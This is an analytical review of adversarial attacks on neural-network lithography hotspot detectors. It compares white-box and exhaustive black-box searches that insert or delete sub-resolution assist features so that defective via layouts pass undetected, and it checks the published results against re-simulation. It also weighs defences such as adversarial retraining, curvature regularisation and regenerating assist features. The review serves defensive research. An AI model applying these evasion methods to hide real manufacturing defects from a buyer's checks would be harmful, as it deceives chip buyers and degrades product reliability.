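The gradient-guided search's shortlist appears to have missed more than a quarter of the clips whose verdict a single SRAF could change. In its first round, the black-box attack tests every placement on the grid, so it always finds such an SRAF if the grid contains one. It found one for about 18% of the clips on Network A, compared with about 13% for the gradient-guided search. The 18% is a rough figure because there were only 150 clips.

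A detector that resists a particular white-box attack program may still fail against black-box trial and error, because the program can be weaker than an exhaustive search. Pan and colleagues tested their defence only against a white-box attacker because that is the strongest kind. This is true of what the attacker knows, since a white-box attacker can always run the black-box search as well, but it isn't necessarily true of the program used in a test.

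### Still a greedy search

In each round, the black-box attack tries every candidate SRAF, adds the best one, and keeps it in all later rounds. This greedy search can miss a better combination of SRAFs, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that the attack guarantees the highest possible success rate for a given step size.

In an example with invented numbers, a clip starts with a hotspot probability of 0.80. SRAF X lowers it to 0.62, Y to 0.68 and Z to 0.70, so the program inserts X. The best addition to X lowers the probability only to 0.53, so the program has to add a third SRAF. Y and Z together would have lowered it to 0.47 and changed the verdict with only two SRAFs. Inserting X may also rule out a better combination, because no other SRAF can go within 40 nm of it.

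Testing every pair of placements would avoid this, but 1,600 placements form about 1.3 million pairs, which would take around 19 hours per clip at the speed of the published program. A faster compromise would be to carry the ten best clips forward from each round instead of one, which would take about ten times as long as the present search.

The search also tried only some of the insertions that the edit rules permit, and no removals. Permitted edits that fool Network B may therefore exist for the 10 clips on which the attack failed.

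### When the detector returns only a label

This search relies on the detector's probability output. If the detector returned only "hotspot" or "non-hotspot", the attacker could still test every first-round placement and find the same single SRAFs as before, which would hide about 18% of the detected hotspots on Network A and 10% on Network B. For the remaining clips, all 1,600 answers would be "hotspot", and the attacker could not tell a placement that lowers the probability to 0.51 from one that raises it to 0.95.

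An attacker who sees only labels could insert legal SRAFs at random until the label changes, then remove any that aren't needed for the change. Whether this would work depends on how often random SRAFs change the label, which none of the studies of hotspot detectors measured. Liu and colleagues didn't test this kind of attacker.

Withholding the probability is therefore a simple precaution that would probably help, but it is easy to undo by accident. Designers may want to adjust the threshold at which the tool reports a hotspot, to trade false alarms against missed hotspots. If the vendor's copy has that setting, the vendor can recover a clip's probability to within about a thousandth by running the clip at ten thresholds, halving the range each time.

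### A more accurate detector

Networks A and B were not very accurate even before the attack, so a better detector might have resisted it. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues attacked a better detector, which they had trained on part of the ICCAD 2012 contest data. Its design was close to Network A's. The contest clips show printed shapes in an area of 1,200 by 1,200 nm and contain no SRAFs for the attack to imitate.

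Hotspots are rare in this data. The training set had 95 among 4,547 clips, and the test set had 177 among 32,067. The detector found 164 of the 177, or 92.7%, and correctly passed 98.5% of the harmless clips. (Because harmless clips are so common, the remaining 1.5% still amount to about 480 false alarms, roughly three for every hotspot found.)

The team reused the black-box search, this time adding printed pieces of metal shaped like a square, a rectangle, a zigzag or a T.

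The search made the detector miss 127 of the 164 hotspots it had originally caught, or 77.4%. The detector now caught only 37 of all 177 hotspots, so its hotspot accuracy fell from 92.7% to 21%. On average, an attack took 63.5 seconds and added 4.5 shapes, which covered 2.1% of the clip, seven times the share that the SRAFs covered on Network A. The average shape was nearly twice the size of the largest permitted SRAF.

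High accuracy on ordinary clips didn't protect this detector. One possible reason is that the test hotspots in this collection closely resemble the training hotspots, as Reddy and colleagues found. A few unfamiliar pieces of metal might be enough to remove that resemblance. Nobody has tested this explanation on the attacked detector.

The attack succeeded less often here than on Network A or B, and the detector's higher accuracy may have been part of the reason. But the layouts, the added shapes and the placement rules also changed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy made the detector more robust.

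The result is further weakened because the team had to infer its design rules. A real rule set might forbid some of the added shapes, for example because they are too small to stand alone. Even a legal piece of unconnected metal can slightly slow signals in nearby wires, and the team didn't check for this.

Liu and colleagues could not simulate the edited clips. They argue that the edits were too small to have repaired many hotspots, as simulation had confirmed for most of the SRAF edits. But the comparison is weak because the new shapes were larger, could be placed 45 nm from existing metal, well within optical reach, and were supposed to print. Some may have repaired the defect they were meant to hide, and others may have created a new one. The 77.4% is therefore a perturbation success rate, and the true attack success rate is unknown.

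### Do edits made for one detector fool another?

An attacker who can't query the buyer's detector can still train a similar one, run a white-box attack on it and hope that the edits also fool the real detector. Researchers call this transfer. Yang and colleagues studied only white-box attacks, reasoning that these also serve a black-box attacker because adversarial examples transfer. They cited general machine-learning research from 2016 and did not test transfer on hotspot detectors.

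In the journal version of their study, Liu and colleagues took the clips that had fooled Network A in the white-box attack, 498 by their count, and gave them to Network B and the 13-layer variant of A. All three networks had essentially the same accuracy on unedited clips.

None of the edited clips fooled Network B, and 10.5% of them (about 52) fooled the 13-layer network. Liu and colleagues take this as a hint that the networks learned different features and that an adversarial edit works only on the detector it was made for.

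The zero is surprising because Network B misses 28% of hotspots even when nobody has edited them. If its mistakes were unrelated to A's, it would have missed about 140 of these clips even without the edits. Either A and B fail on almost exactly the same unedited hotspots, or the team counted only the clips that B had classified correctly beforehand. The paper doesn't say which. The 10.5% is also in doubt, since the 13-layer network might have missed some or all of those 52 clips before the edits. To measure transfer properly, the team would have had to report how each network classified the same clips before and after the edits.

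The test also made transfer harder for the attacker. The white-box program stops as soon as Network A's hotspot probability falls below 0.5, so many of the edits only just fooled the network they were made for. An attacker relying on transfer would keep adding SRAFs to build up a margin, or would choose SRAFs that lower the probability on several of the attacker's own detectors at once. Liu and colleagues tried neither, and they didn't test whether edits made for B fool A. However, the 13-layer network was likely trained on the same 8,000 clips as the other two, which would have made transfer easier. A real vendor would probably have to train a substitute on different layouts.

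Research in other fields suggests that whether an attack built on one network also fools another depends on what the two networks have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors of faked images. Under one attack, transfer depended most on whether the two detectors shared a backbone, the main body of the network. Under another, shared pretraining and training data mattered most. *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) reports that adversarial samples often failed to transfer between detectors of malicious network traffic. In one set of tests, on two networks with the same design but different training data, inputs that fooled one network at least 98% of the time fooled the other at most 11% of the time.

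Low transfer would make a second detector useful. If Network B does flag every clip that was edited to fool A, a buyer could run both and investigate any clip that either one flags. This would raise the false-alarm rate above the 28% of harmless clips that each network already flags. The protection would last only as long as the vendor couldn't query both networks, because a vendor with access to both could use the exhaustive search to minimise the higher of the two probabilities.

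Pattern matching could serve as the second check. Liu and colleagues expect a fuzzy matcher, which accepts near misses, to match a slightly edited hotspot to the original if the original is in its library. An exact matcher would fail because a single added SRAF makes the clip differ from every entry.

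## Whether the edited layouts still print badly

Engineers add SRAFs to help vias print, so an added SRAF that changes a detector's prediction to non-hotspot may have repaired the clip. Liu and colleagues simulated their edited clips again and found that about four in five were still hotspots.

### Simulating the edited clips again

The team relabelled the edited clips using the same simulation settings and 2 nm limit on edge placement error (EPE) as for the original labels. The true attack success rate is the perturbation success rate multiplied by the share of relabelled clips that are still hotspots.

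| Attack | Perturbation success rate | Relabelled clips that are still hotspots | True attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Network A | 99.7% | 84.4% | about 84% |
| White-box, Network B | 85.5% | 77.4% | about 66% |
| Black-box, Network A | 99.7% | 86.7% | about 86% |
| Black-box, Network B | 93.3% | 77.9% | about 73% |

The products agree with the true rates in the journal version. The white-box attack on Network B changed the classification of about 428 of 500 detected hotspots, and about 331 of those 428 were still hotspots. In the other 97 or so, the added SRAFs had brought every measured via edge within 2 nm of its target.

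In the 2019 preprint, Liu and colleagues gave the simulation results but not the products, and the abstract presented 99.7% simply as the attack's success rate. The journal version describes that figure as how often the attack changed the detector's prediction.

The black-box percentages come from only 150 clips per network, so sampling error alone could move them by five to seven points, and the small differences between the two attacks on the same network mean little. (The black-box attack probably changed all 150 verdicts on Network A, since 86.7% matches 130 clips out of 150 but no whole number out of 149.) A larger sample supports the white-box figure for Network A. While preparing to retrain it, the team attacked 2,070 hotspots from the training set, and simulation confirmed 1,725 of the results (83%) as hidden hotspots.

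A saboteur with a simulator could probably do better, by rejecting any final SRAF that repaired the clip and trying the next best one.

### More SRAFs, more accidental repairs

Liu and colleagues take the lower true rates on Network B as a sign that the deeper network is more robust. More of B's changed predictions were correct, but the attacks also added more SRAFs to its clips.

A rough calculation suggests that those extra SRAFs could explain the difference in repairs between the two networks. The white-box attack repaired 15.6% of the relabelled clips on Network A with an average of 5.3 SRAFs, and 22.6% on Network B with 8.3, which is 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points per SRAF. The black-box attack repaired 3.2 and 3.0 points per SRAF. If each added SRAF has about a 3% chance of repairing the clip whichever network is attacked, the number of SRAFs accounts for the whole difference. The calculation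 relies on averages, so a proper check would compare clips that received the same number of SRAFs.

The simulations also showed changes in the number of defects that don't affect a clip's label. In one clip, a single added SRAF reduced the number of defects without removing them all. In another, the SRAFs from one attack created a new defect, while those from the other attack left the number unchanged. Liu and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred. Some of their confirmed successes may therefore be partial repairs, where some drop in the detector's hotspot probability was justified but the clip should still have been classified as a hotspot.

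### What the 2 nm label leaves out

The hotspot label records only whether a clip's largest EPE exceeds the limit. An edit that lowers this EPE from 2.1 to 1.9 nm hardly changes the print, but the clip then counts as repaired and the attack as a failure. If an edit lowers it from 6 to 2.1 nm, the attack counts as a success even though the SRAFs removed most of the error. Liu and colleagues publish no EPE values from before and after the attack, so it is unclear how many clips were close to the limit.

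The label also depends on the worst of many measurements. A clip with ten vias has 40 measuring points, and a measurement above 2 nm at any one of them makes the clip a hotspot. An SRAF that repairs one via leaves the label unchanged if another via still fails, or if the SRAF pushes a neighbour over the limit. Clips with several defects will therefore usually remain hotspots after a few insertions, whatever the detector has learned. Clips with a single defect would be a harder test of the attack, but the study doesn't report them separately.

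Other limits concern what the team simulated and measured:

- **Printed SRAFs.** The label covers only via edges, so a clip could count as repaired even if an inserted SRAF printed as an unwanted hole, which would make the true attack success rate too low.
- **Focus and dose.** The published labelling rule mentions no variation in either. SRAFs matter most when focus drifts, so an edit could bring a via within 2 nm at best focus and still narrow its process window.
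- **Repeated correction.** Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they ran OPC again after the attack. Calibre had adjusted the via openings to suit the original SRAFs, and an engineer who added another would normally readjust them. Simulating the clip without this step is a fair test of what an attacker would hand over, but it makes a well-placed SRAF look less useful than it could be.

Whether the simulator labels a layout a hotspot also depends on its model of the process. Reddy and colleagues relabelled patterns from the ICCAD 2012 collection using newer lithographic models, which flagged only the more severe defects. Training hotspots fell from 1,303 to 467, and test hotspots from 2,750 to 1,001. The researchers had also left out a small share of patterns from another manufacturing process, but they attribute the fall to the new models.

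A clip that is still a hotspot wouldn't necessarily produce a faulty chip, and nobody has tested whether the vias in these clips would conduct. But the simulations show that most of the edits left the clip outside the tolerance the detector was trained to enforce.

### Attacks without a second simulation

Later studies of this kind of attack provide less evidence about printing. Yang and colleagues didn't report simulating their edited clips, but their attack made at most three edits. Liu and colleagues' experiments had a repair rate of about 3% per SRAF. At that rate, three insertions would have repaired fewer than a tenth of the clips that Yang and colleagues' attack relabelled.

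That estimate doesn't cover removals. Deleting an SRAF that Calibre placed to help a via seems less likely to repair the via than adding one. However, interference can help or hurt the via's printing, and only simulation would show which effect a deletion has.

The uncertainty is greater for the attacks by Pan and colleagues, who allowed up to 20 edits per clip. They count an attack as successful if the detector finds a hotspot before the edits but not afterwards, which assumes that the hotspot is still there. If some edits did remove the hotspot, a detector that correctly stopped flagging those clips would look less robust than one that kept flagging them.

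The same assumption affects Pan and colleagues' training data. For one of their defences, they added 750 edited clips to the training set and labelled them all as hotspots. Their published procedure doesn't include simulating these clips. Liu and colleagues simulated their edited clips first and kept only the confirmed hotspots. If SRAFs repaired clips as often in Pan and colleagues' data as they did on Network A, about 117 of the 750 labels would be wrong.

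### How random SRAFs would compare

None of these studies tested random legal insertions for comparison. Such a test would measure the detector's ordinary errors and help to interpret the repairs.

The white-box attack on Network A repaired 15.6% of the clips it relabelled, but the published results don't show whether random SRAFs, in the same numbers, would have done as well. If random SRAFs repaired 16% of hotspots, the network's new label would carry no information about whether the edit had helped. If they repaired only 3%, the attack would have been about five times as likely to choose SRAFs that worked. Network A would then have learned something about where SRAFs help, although most of its new labels were still wrong.

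The closest substitute is the transfer test, in which none of the clips edited to fool Network A fooled Network B. The attack chose those SRAFs without using B's weights or output, so they were closer to arbitrary edits for B, though not a random sample.

The simulation results make Network B's zero harder to interpret. About 78 of the 498 clips that had fooled Network A were no longer hotspots. Network B correctly labels 72% of ordinary non-hotspots, so it should have labelled about 56 of these 78 as non-hotspots. If it really labelled all 498 clips as hotspots, it was wrong about every clip that was no longer a hotspot. Otherwise, the team must have counted non-hotspot labels only on clips that were still hotspots in simulation.

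### Why the network gets these clips wrong

Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the networks haven't fully learned the physics, but this doesn't identify the cause. A network could have a poor model of the optics because of its training data, a misleading shortcut or a lack of detail in the input.

The training data probably contains few examples of an SRAF in a useless or harmful position, because Calibre placed every SRAF in it to improve the print. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network's output can be unpredictable in regions of the input space that have no training data. They take this idea from general machine-learning research and don't test it on layouts.

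Some indirect evidence supports this. The two detectors that Reddy and colleagues retrained found less than 15% of the hotspots that resembled nothing in the training set. An edited clip, however, differs from a familiar one by a few rectangles. *LithoHoD* (2024), a study with co-authors at the chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation, similarly argues that detectors built on object-detection networks learn to recognise only the problem patterns in their training data. It proposes building a lithography simulator into the detector.

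Retraining Network A on edited clips also made it harder to fool and left its accuracy on ordinary clips unchanged. This could be because the original data had a gap, or because the network had learned a misleading shortcut that the edited clips discouraged.

A network might learn a shortcut and treat SRAFs as a sign of good printing. Calibre can insert more of them where there is room, so clips with many SRAFs may print well more often than crowded clips with few. A network that relied on this correlation would lower its hotspot probability for any added SRAF, whether or not it improved printing. No study reports whether the correlation exists.

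Several results count against a simple version of this explanation. Pan and colleagues show a clip in which deleting one SRAF changed the verdict to non-hotspot. Networks A and B were trained on the same clips and should have picked up the same shortcut, yet edits made for A didn't fool B. The detector trained on ICCAD 2012 data was also easy to fool with printed metal, although its clips contained no SRAFs. A network could still depend on more specific arrangements of SRAFs, which would be harder to detect.

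The loss of detail in the cosine transform is the only explanation that anyone has tested directly. The network with 160 coefficients per block was at least as easy to fool as the original, so the missing detail is unlikely to be the main problem. But this evidence comes from one trained network, and 160 coefficients are only 1.6% of the 10,000 in a full block.

There is also direct evidence that the detectors model the optics poorly, although most of it comes from unedited metal layouts. Sun and colleagues found that the heatmaps of existing detectors often missed the simulated defect and its surroundings. Wang and colleagues argue that a convolutional network trained only on hotspot labels has difficulty learning small variations in the shape and position of metal polygons. Network A missed 29% of ordinary via hotspots, which is consistent with this. None of these results shows which particular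 error an added SRAF exploits.

The attack may work by exploiting random error alone, without any particular weakness in the network. Suppose the network estimates the effect of each possible SRAF correctly on average, but with random error. A search that picks the most favourable of 1,600 estimates will tend to pick one with a large error. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest would average about 3.4 standard deviations. Neighbouring placements probably have similar errors, so there may be only about 100 effectively independent ones, which would lower the figure to about 2.5. The attacker can then repeat the selection up to 20 times.

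If this is the main cause, a detector could judge ordinary SRAFs fairly well and still fail against a search for adversarial edits. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, but no published experiment tests it.

### Separating the explanations by experiment

Researchers could start with 100 via hotspots that the detector correctly identifies, make 100 copies of each, and insert one random legal SRAF into every copy. They would run the simulator and the detector on all 10,000 clips and record each clip's label and largest EPE in nanometres. Sun and colleagues' own simulations took 3.8 seconds per clip, and at that rate simulating all 10,000 would take less than 11 hours.

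The results would show how often random SRAFs change the detector's classification, how often they repair a hotspot, and whether the detector's hotspot probability falls when the EPE falls. If the probability and the EPE usually rise and fall together, but not at the placements the attack selects, the search is probably exploiting ordinary errors. If they are unrelated, the network has learned little about how SRAFs affect the print.

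One could test for the shortcut by adding SRAFs so far from every via that no simulated EPE changes. If the hotspot probability still fell consistently, the network must be responding to the presence of SRAFs rather than to their effect on printing.

Testing for a gap in the data would require retraining two groups of networks, one with extra clips that have random legal SRAFs and simulated labels, and the other with the same number of extra clips that have SRAFs placed by Calibre. If only the random SRAFs made the networks harder to fool, the original data probably lacked useful examples. Researchers could test the transform by keeping the clips fixed and varying the input from 32 coefficients per block to the full image.

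Each version would need several training runs and a test against both the white-box attack and the black-box search. It would also help to report separately the attacks that changed the detector's classification without lowering the clip's largest EPE, because even a partial repair couldn't explain those changes.

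## Training detectors to resist the edits

The detectors had no clips with misleading SRAFs in their training data, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2020 and lowered the success rate of their white-box attack on Network A from 99.7% to 37.2%. Two years later, Pan and colleagues reported that a smaller addition of such clips had made their own detector slightly easier to fool. They got better results by changing the training objective to make the detector's response to legal edits smoother.

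### Retraining on edited clips

Liu and colleagues call their method adversarial retraining. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the white-box attack on every training hotspot that the network classifies correctly.
2. Simulate the edited clips that now get a non-hotspot verdict, and discard any that the edits have repaired.
3. Add the remaining clips to the training data, labelled as hotspots.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged set, then start again with the new network.

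Network A correctly classified 2,070 of its 2,774 training hotspots. The team attacked and simulated these to produce 1,725 new training clips, then retrained on them to get a network called A′. A′ correctly classified 3,910 of the 4,499 hotspots now in the training set. In the second round, the team attacked all 3,910, including clips that already carried SRAFs from the first round, and added another 2,141 clips. The two rounds added 3,866 clips in total, 39% more than the 2,774 hotspots the team began with.

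| | Network A | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation success rate | 99.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| Average number of SRAFs added | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Average attack time per clip | 8.6 s | 18.2 s | 22.9 s |
| Hotspot accuracy, unedited clips | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy, unedited clips | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Overall accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on hotspots and on non-hotspots. The network therefore still passed about 74% of the harmless clips, and it didn't become more robust simply by flagging more clips as hotspots.

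The retrained network is the same size as the original, so it runs just as fast, but preparing the clips for retraining takes extra time. At its average speed, the white-box attack needed about 5 hours for the first round and 20 hours for the second. The black-box attack finds more of the edits that work, but the team ruled it out because it would have taken over eight days for the first round alone.

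The team didn't simulate the test clips that fooled the retrained networks, so the true attack success rates against those networks are unknown. The training clips give some indication. Simulation confirmed 83% of the attacks on Network A's training hotspots as hidden hotspots, and 55% of the attacks on those of A′. There was no third round, so the final network has no such figure. If each added SRAF again had about a 3% chance of repairing the clip, the true attack success rate against the final network would be roughly 29%.

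### What did the extra clips teach?

A′ correctly classified 3,910 training hotspots. At most 2,774 of these were unedited, so at least 1,136 were edited, or about 66% of the 1,725 edited clips. The real share was probably much higher. If A′ correctly classified 80% of the unedited hotspots, slightly more than Network A had, it correctly classified 98% of the edited ones.

After one round of retraining, the same attack still found new edits that worked on 74% of the test hotspots, down 26 points. The network seems to have learned more about the particular edits it was shown than about edits in general. A second round lowered the success rate by another 36 points. Two rounds are too few to tell where the decline would level off.

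Another problem is that the team kept only edited clips that were still hotspots, so the training set contained no safe edited clips. In the first round alone, the edits probably repaired about 340 clips in simulation, and the published procedure discards them. A network trained on the rest could learn that an SRAF in a place where Calibre wouldn't put one means a hotspot, whether or not the via prints.

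That rule would help detect tampering and lower the perturbation success rate. But the detector might still flag a clip after an engineer had repaired its hotspot by inserting an SRAF by hand. This wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures, because Calibre placed every SRAF in the ordinary test clips. Adding the repaired clips to the training data as non-hotspots would discourage the shortcut and require no further simulation. Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

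### Penalising curvature

Pan and colleagues build on curvature regularisation (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed for image classifiers. Training normally minimises the loss ℓ(x), which is small when the detector assigns a high probability to the correct label of clip x. CURE adds a penalty for how sharply the loss curves as the clip changes.

An example with invented numbers shows why bending matters. A detector gives a hotspot a probability of 0.80. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, here 0.22. The verdict changes when the probability falls to 0.50, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. Suppose an attacker changes the clip by an amount t in some direction, and the loss follows

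ℓ(t) = 0.22 + 0.05t + ½ct²

where c is the curvature. If c is 0, the attacker has to go as far as t = 9.4 to change the verdict. If c is 0.1, t = 2.6 is enough, although the loss starts out rising at the same rate.

In a real clip the curvature depends on the direction of the change. The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of pixels, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Ideally, the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. For an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, H would have about 18 trillion entries, far too many to compute. But the product Hz is roughly the change in the gradient over a short step:

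Hz ≈ [ ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ] / h

Here h is the length of the step. This takes only two gradients. CURE also drops the average over random directions and uses one direction in which the loss tends to bend sharply, given by the signs of the gradient:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

Leaving out the division by h, the penalty is

L(x) = ‖ ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ‖²

and training minimises ℓ(x) + λL(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

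A loss that rises steeply but linearly incurs no penalty, so the ordinary part of the objective has to keep the slope low. A more linear loss also helps attackers in one respect, because they can then use the gradient to predict more accurately the effect of inserting a whole SRAF.

### A step built from the legal edits

The sign step suits attacks on photographs, which change every pixel slightly. On a mask it would also change pixels inside the vias and in the forbidden zones around them, which no valid edit can touch. Pan and colleagues replace it with a step that follows the edit rules:

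z′ = (mᵢ − mᵣ) / ‖mᵢ − mᵣ‖

Both mᵢ and mᵣ are binary maps of the clip. The map mᵢ is 1 wherever the rules leave room for a new SRAF, except far from any via. The map mᵣ is 1 on every SRAF already in the clip. The step therefore brightens the areas where an SRAF could appear, darkens the SRAFs that an attacker could delete, and leaves other areas unchanged. The rest of the penalty stays the same.

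This restricts the step to pixels that an attacker can change, but the step is still much smaller than a real edit. Dividing by the length of mᵢ − mᵣ gives the step a length of 1 however many pixels it covers. If the two maps cover a million pixels between them, each pixel changes by only 0.001 when h is 1. Inserting one SRAF of 40 by 90 nm changes about 3,600 pixels by 1 each, which is a step of length 60. The penalty therefore measures the curvature of the loss only very close to the original clip.

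The direction also differs from a real edit. The step combines every possible insertion with the removal of every existing SRAF, and in this example the change made by inserting one SRAF is about 87 degrees from it. The penalty may still help, because it covers the change in the gradient at every pixel, including those under any one SRAF. But the argument for this direction is loose, so the case for using it depends on the experiment.

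The team used different settings for the two directions. Ordinary CURE had h = 6 and λ = 0.33, and the rule-guided version had h = 1 and λ = 0.2. Since the penalty isn't divided by h², a step six times as long makes it about 36 times as large for the same curvature. With the larger λ as well, the ordinary version gave curvature about 60 times as much weight. Pan and colleagues report no run with matched settings, so some of the difference in results could come from the strength of the penalty rather than the direction.

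### Results with up to 20 edits

The team trained four versions of one detector, which closely resembles Network A, on data that included 5,012 hotspots. The first had no defence. The team trained the second from scratch after adding 750 edited hotspots, about 15% of the original number. The third used the ordinary penalty, and the fourth used the rule-guided penalty. The team then attacked all four on the same 400 test hotspots with the group gradient method, the white-box attack that weighs insertions and removals together.

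| Training | Hotspot accuracy before attack | Hotspot accuracy after attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.3% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary CURE | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.1% |
| Rule-guided CURE | 85.0% | 69.0% | 18.8% |

The reported attack success is a perturbation success rate.

Rule-guided CURE raised the share of hotspots caught under attack by 25 points. About a third of that gain came from the detector recognising more hotspots before any attack, 85.0% against 74.3%. If it had started from 74.3% with the same attack success rate, it would have caught about 60% under attack. Pan and colleagues attribute the higher starting accuracy to less overfitting, which is plausible because a curvature penalty discourages a network from bending its decision boundary around individual training clips.

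A detector can also catch more hotspots by flagging more clips overall, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. It does give the ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen non-hotspot (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). With the edits in place, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.786 without a defence to 0.881 with rule-guided CURE. Because this measure doesn't depend on the threshold, a general tendency to flag more clips is unlikely to explain the improvement. The paper also cites the increase as evidence that the defence doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary clips, but the hotspots in the test had been edited, so the increase can't show that.

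Rule-guided CURE's lead over ordinary CURE is less certain. The attack hid 64 of the 340 hotspots that the rule-guided detector had caught, and 76 of the 328 caught by the ordinary CURE detector. Chance could produce a gap of that size, and the ordinary version did marginally better on one of the four groups of test clips. The study also trained only one network of each kind. The attack succeeded about half as often against either version as against the undefended detector, and that difference is too large to be luck in the choice of clips.

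### A conflict in the figures

An attack can only lower hotspot accuracy by hiding hotspots that the detector had caught, so the success rate should equal the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. For three of the four detectors it does, to within half a point. For adversarial training, a fall from 69.0% to 59.5% gives

(69.0 − 59.5) / 69.0 = 13.8%

and the paper reports 44.0%.

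The results for the separate groups suggest that the reported accuracy after the attack, 59.5%, is probably wrong and the average success rate of 44.0% is probably right. Each group has 100 hotspots, and before the attack the adversarially trained detector caught 69, 66, 75 and 66 of them. The reported success rates of 37.7%, 42.4%, 42.7% and 53.0% correspond exactly to 26, 28, 32 and 35 hidden hotspots. Hiding that many would leave an average accuracy of about 39%. Rates invented or copied from elsewhere would be unlikely to all match whole numbers of hotspots. The paper's text also describes adversarial training as worse than no defence.

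If the reverse is true, adversarial training had the lowest attack success rate of the four, and the paper's criticism of it no longer holds. Rule-guided CURE would still have caught more hotspots under attack than adversarial training, 69.0% against 59.5%, because it started from a higher accuracy, so that part of the conclusion holds on either reading.

### Does adversarial training work?

If the 44.0% figure is correct, the two studies seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues cut their attack's success by almost two thirds, while Pan and colleagues did not reduce theirs at all. The most likely reason is the difference in the amount of training. The first round on Network A added hotspots equal to 62% of the original number, and the attack still worked on 73.6% of test clips, so a single round that added 15% could easily have no visible effect.

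Pan and colleagues give a different explanation, that the edited clips cover only a small part of all possible edits and that an attacker can always adapt to the new weights. Both points are true, but they apply equally to Network A, where two larger rounds of adversarial training helped a good deal. Their experiment shows that one small round isn't enough, but it doesn't support their broader view that such training may give little robustness in the end.

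Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the network from scratch or continued from its existing weights. Retraining from scratch may also have weakened the effect, because the attack made the 750 clips to fool the original trained network, and the new one would have started from random weights. If edits transfer as poorly between two training runs of one design as they did from Network A to Network B, the new network would have classified most of the clips correctly anyway and learned little from them. Continuing from the existing weights would have trained the network on clips that target its own weaknesses.

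Wrong labels probably played a smaller part. If about a sixth of the 750 unsimulated clips were no longer hotspots, only about 2% of the hotspot labels in the enlarged set were wrong. These errors could have contributed to the fall in ordinary accuracy from 74.3% to 69.0%, but so could random variation in a single training run.

Both teams used a form of adversarial training that takes less computation than the standard one. In the standard version, which Madry and colleagues established for image classifiers, training creates new adversarial examples against the current weights at every step, so the examples never go out of date. Pan and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps with 128 clips per step, half of them hotspots. At 8.6 seconds per attack, making new SRAF edits to every hotspot at every step would take more than eight months, not counting simulation. Renewing the edited clips a few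 dozen times during training would be a practical compromise, but no published study of hotspot detectors has tried it.

The results don't show which defence is better, because the studies used different attacks, detectors and training data. Attack success rates were 40.8% and 99.7% before the defences were applied, so the final rates of 18.8% and 37.2% aren't directly comparable. The two defences could be combined, since one changes the training data and the other the training objective.

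### Stronger attacks on the defended detectors

Both teams gave the attack program the defended network's weights, so their tests included edits made against that network, not just against an older version. But Liu and colleagues tested the retrained networks with the same program and settings that produced the training clips, and Pan and colleagues ran the group gradient method with its original settings. Neither team tried the exhaustive black-box search on a defended detector, or an attack designed to get around the defence.

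The exhaustive search was not run on the final retrained network, where it might have succeeded considerably more often than the white-box attack. On Network B, 14.5% of hotspots withstood the white-box attack and only 6.7% withstood the exhaustive search. If the search also halved the number of survivors on the retrained network, it would succeed on about 70% of hotspots. This is only a guess based on another network and a sample of 150 clips. The test was feasible, since 150 clips would have taken the team's desktop computer about three days even if every attack had run to the limit of 20 SRAFs.

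Liu and colleagues expect retraining with one attack to give some protection against others, but say they can't guarantee it. An attacker could easily make edits that the training clips didn't cover. All the SRAFs in those clips were horizontal and lay on a 40 nm grid, and the attack never deleted one. The edit rules also allow vertical SRAFs, positions between the grid points, and deletions. Nobody has tested whether the retrained network resists any of these.

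CURE may obstruct the attack program without making the detector more robust. The group gradient method relies on the size of the slopes. In the earlier worked example, an edit with a slope of −0.5 switched on after two updates, and an edit with a slope of −0.05 never did. If a defender divided all of a detector's raw scores by ten, every verdict would stay the same, because only the sign of the score matters, and the same edits could still change it. But each slope would be a tenth as steep, so the program would often fail.

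A penalty on curvature could have a similar effect, since smaller scores are one way to flatten the loss. Pan and colleagues don't report the scores or slopes of their four detectors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came about this way. An attacker could compensate by raising the starting value of λ, the method's weight on the verdict, from 100,000 to a million. The exhaustive search wouldn't need adjusting, because it doesn't use slopes.

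In both published examples, the attack on the rule-guided detector succeeded but took more edits, spread over more of the clip, than it had with no defence. This is better evidence of real robustness than a failed attack would be, though two clips are too few to show how common the effect is. The number of edits needed for each clip would have been more informative than the success rate alone.

### Checks outside the network

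No new defence against SRAF edits seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. By the end of February 2025, the publisher's page for the study by Pan and colleagues listed only two works citing it: a tool for explaining predictions about circuit layouts and an overview of security in machine learning for chip design. Newer detectors, such as the error-marker network of Sun and colleagues, aim for accuracy and interpretability.

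Other defences come from image recognition. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, separates robust training from methods that detect or clean up a suspicious input. Some of these methods look for the high-frequency traces of adversarial noise, and others smooth the image with mean or median filters. Neither approach works well on masks. An inserted SRAF has the same straight edges as a genuine one, so it leaves no noise to detect. A filter strong enough to erase it would also erase the genuine SRAFs, which the detector needs to predict how the vias will print.

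A more suitable way to clean a mask would be to delete every SRAF in a purchased block and generate new ones with the buyer's own software before running the detector. The new SRAFs would depend only on the vias, so this would undo both the vendor's insertions and its deletions. Network A would then catch about 71% of the hotspots, as it does on ordinary clips.

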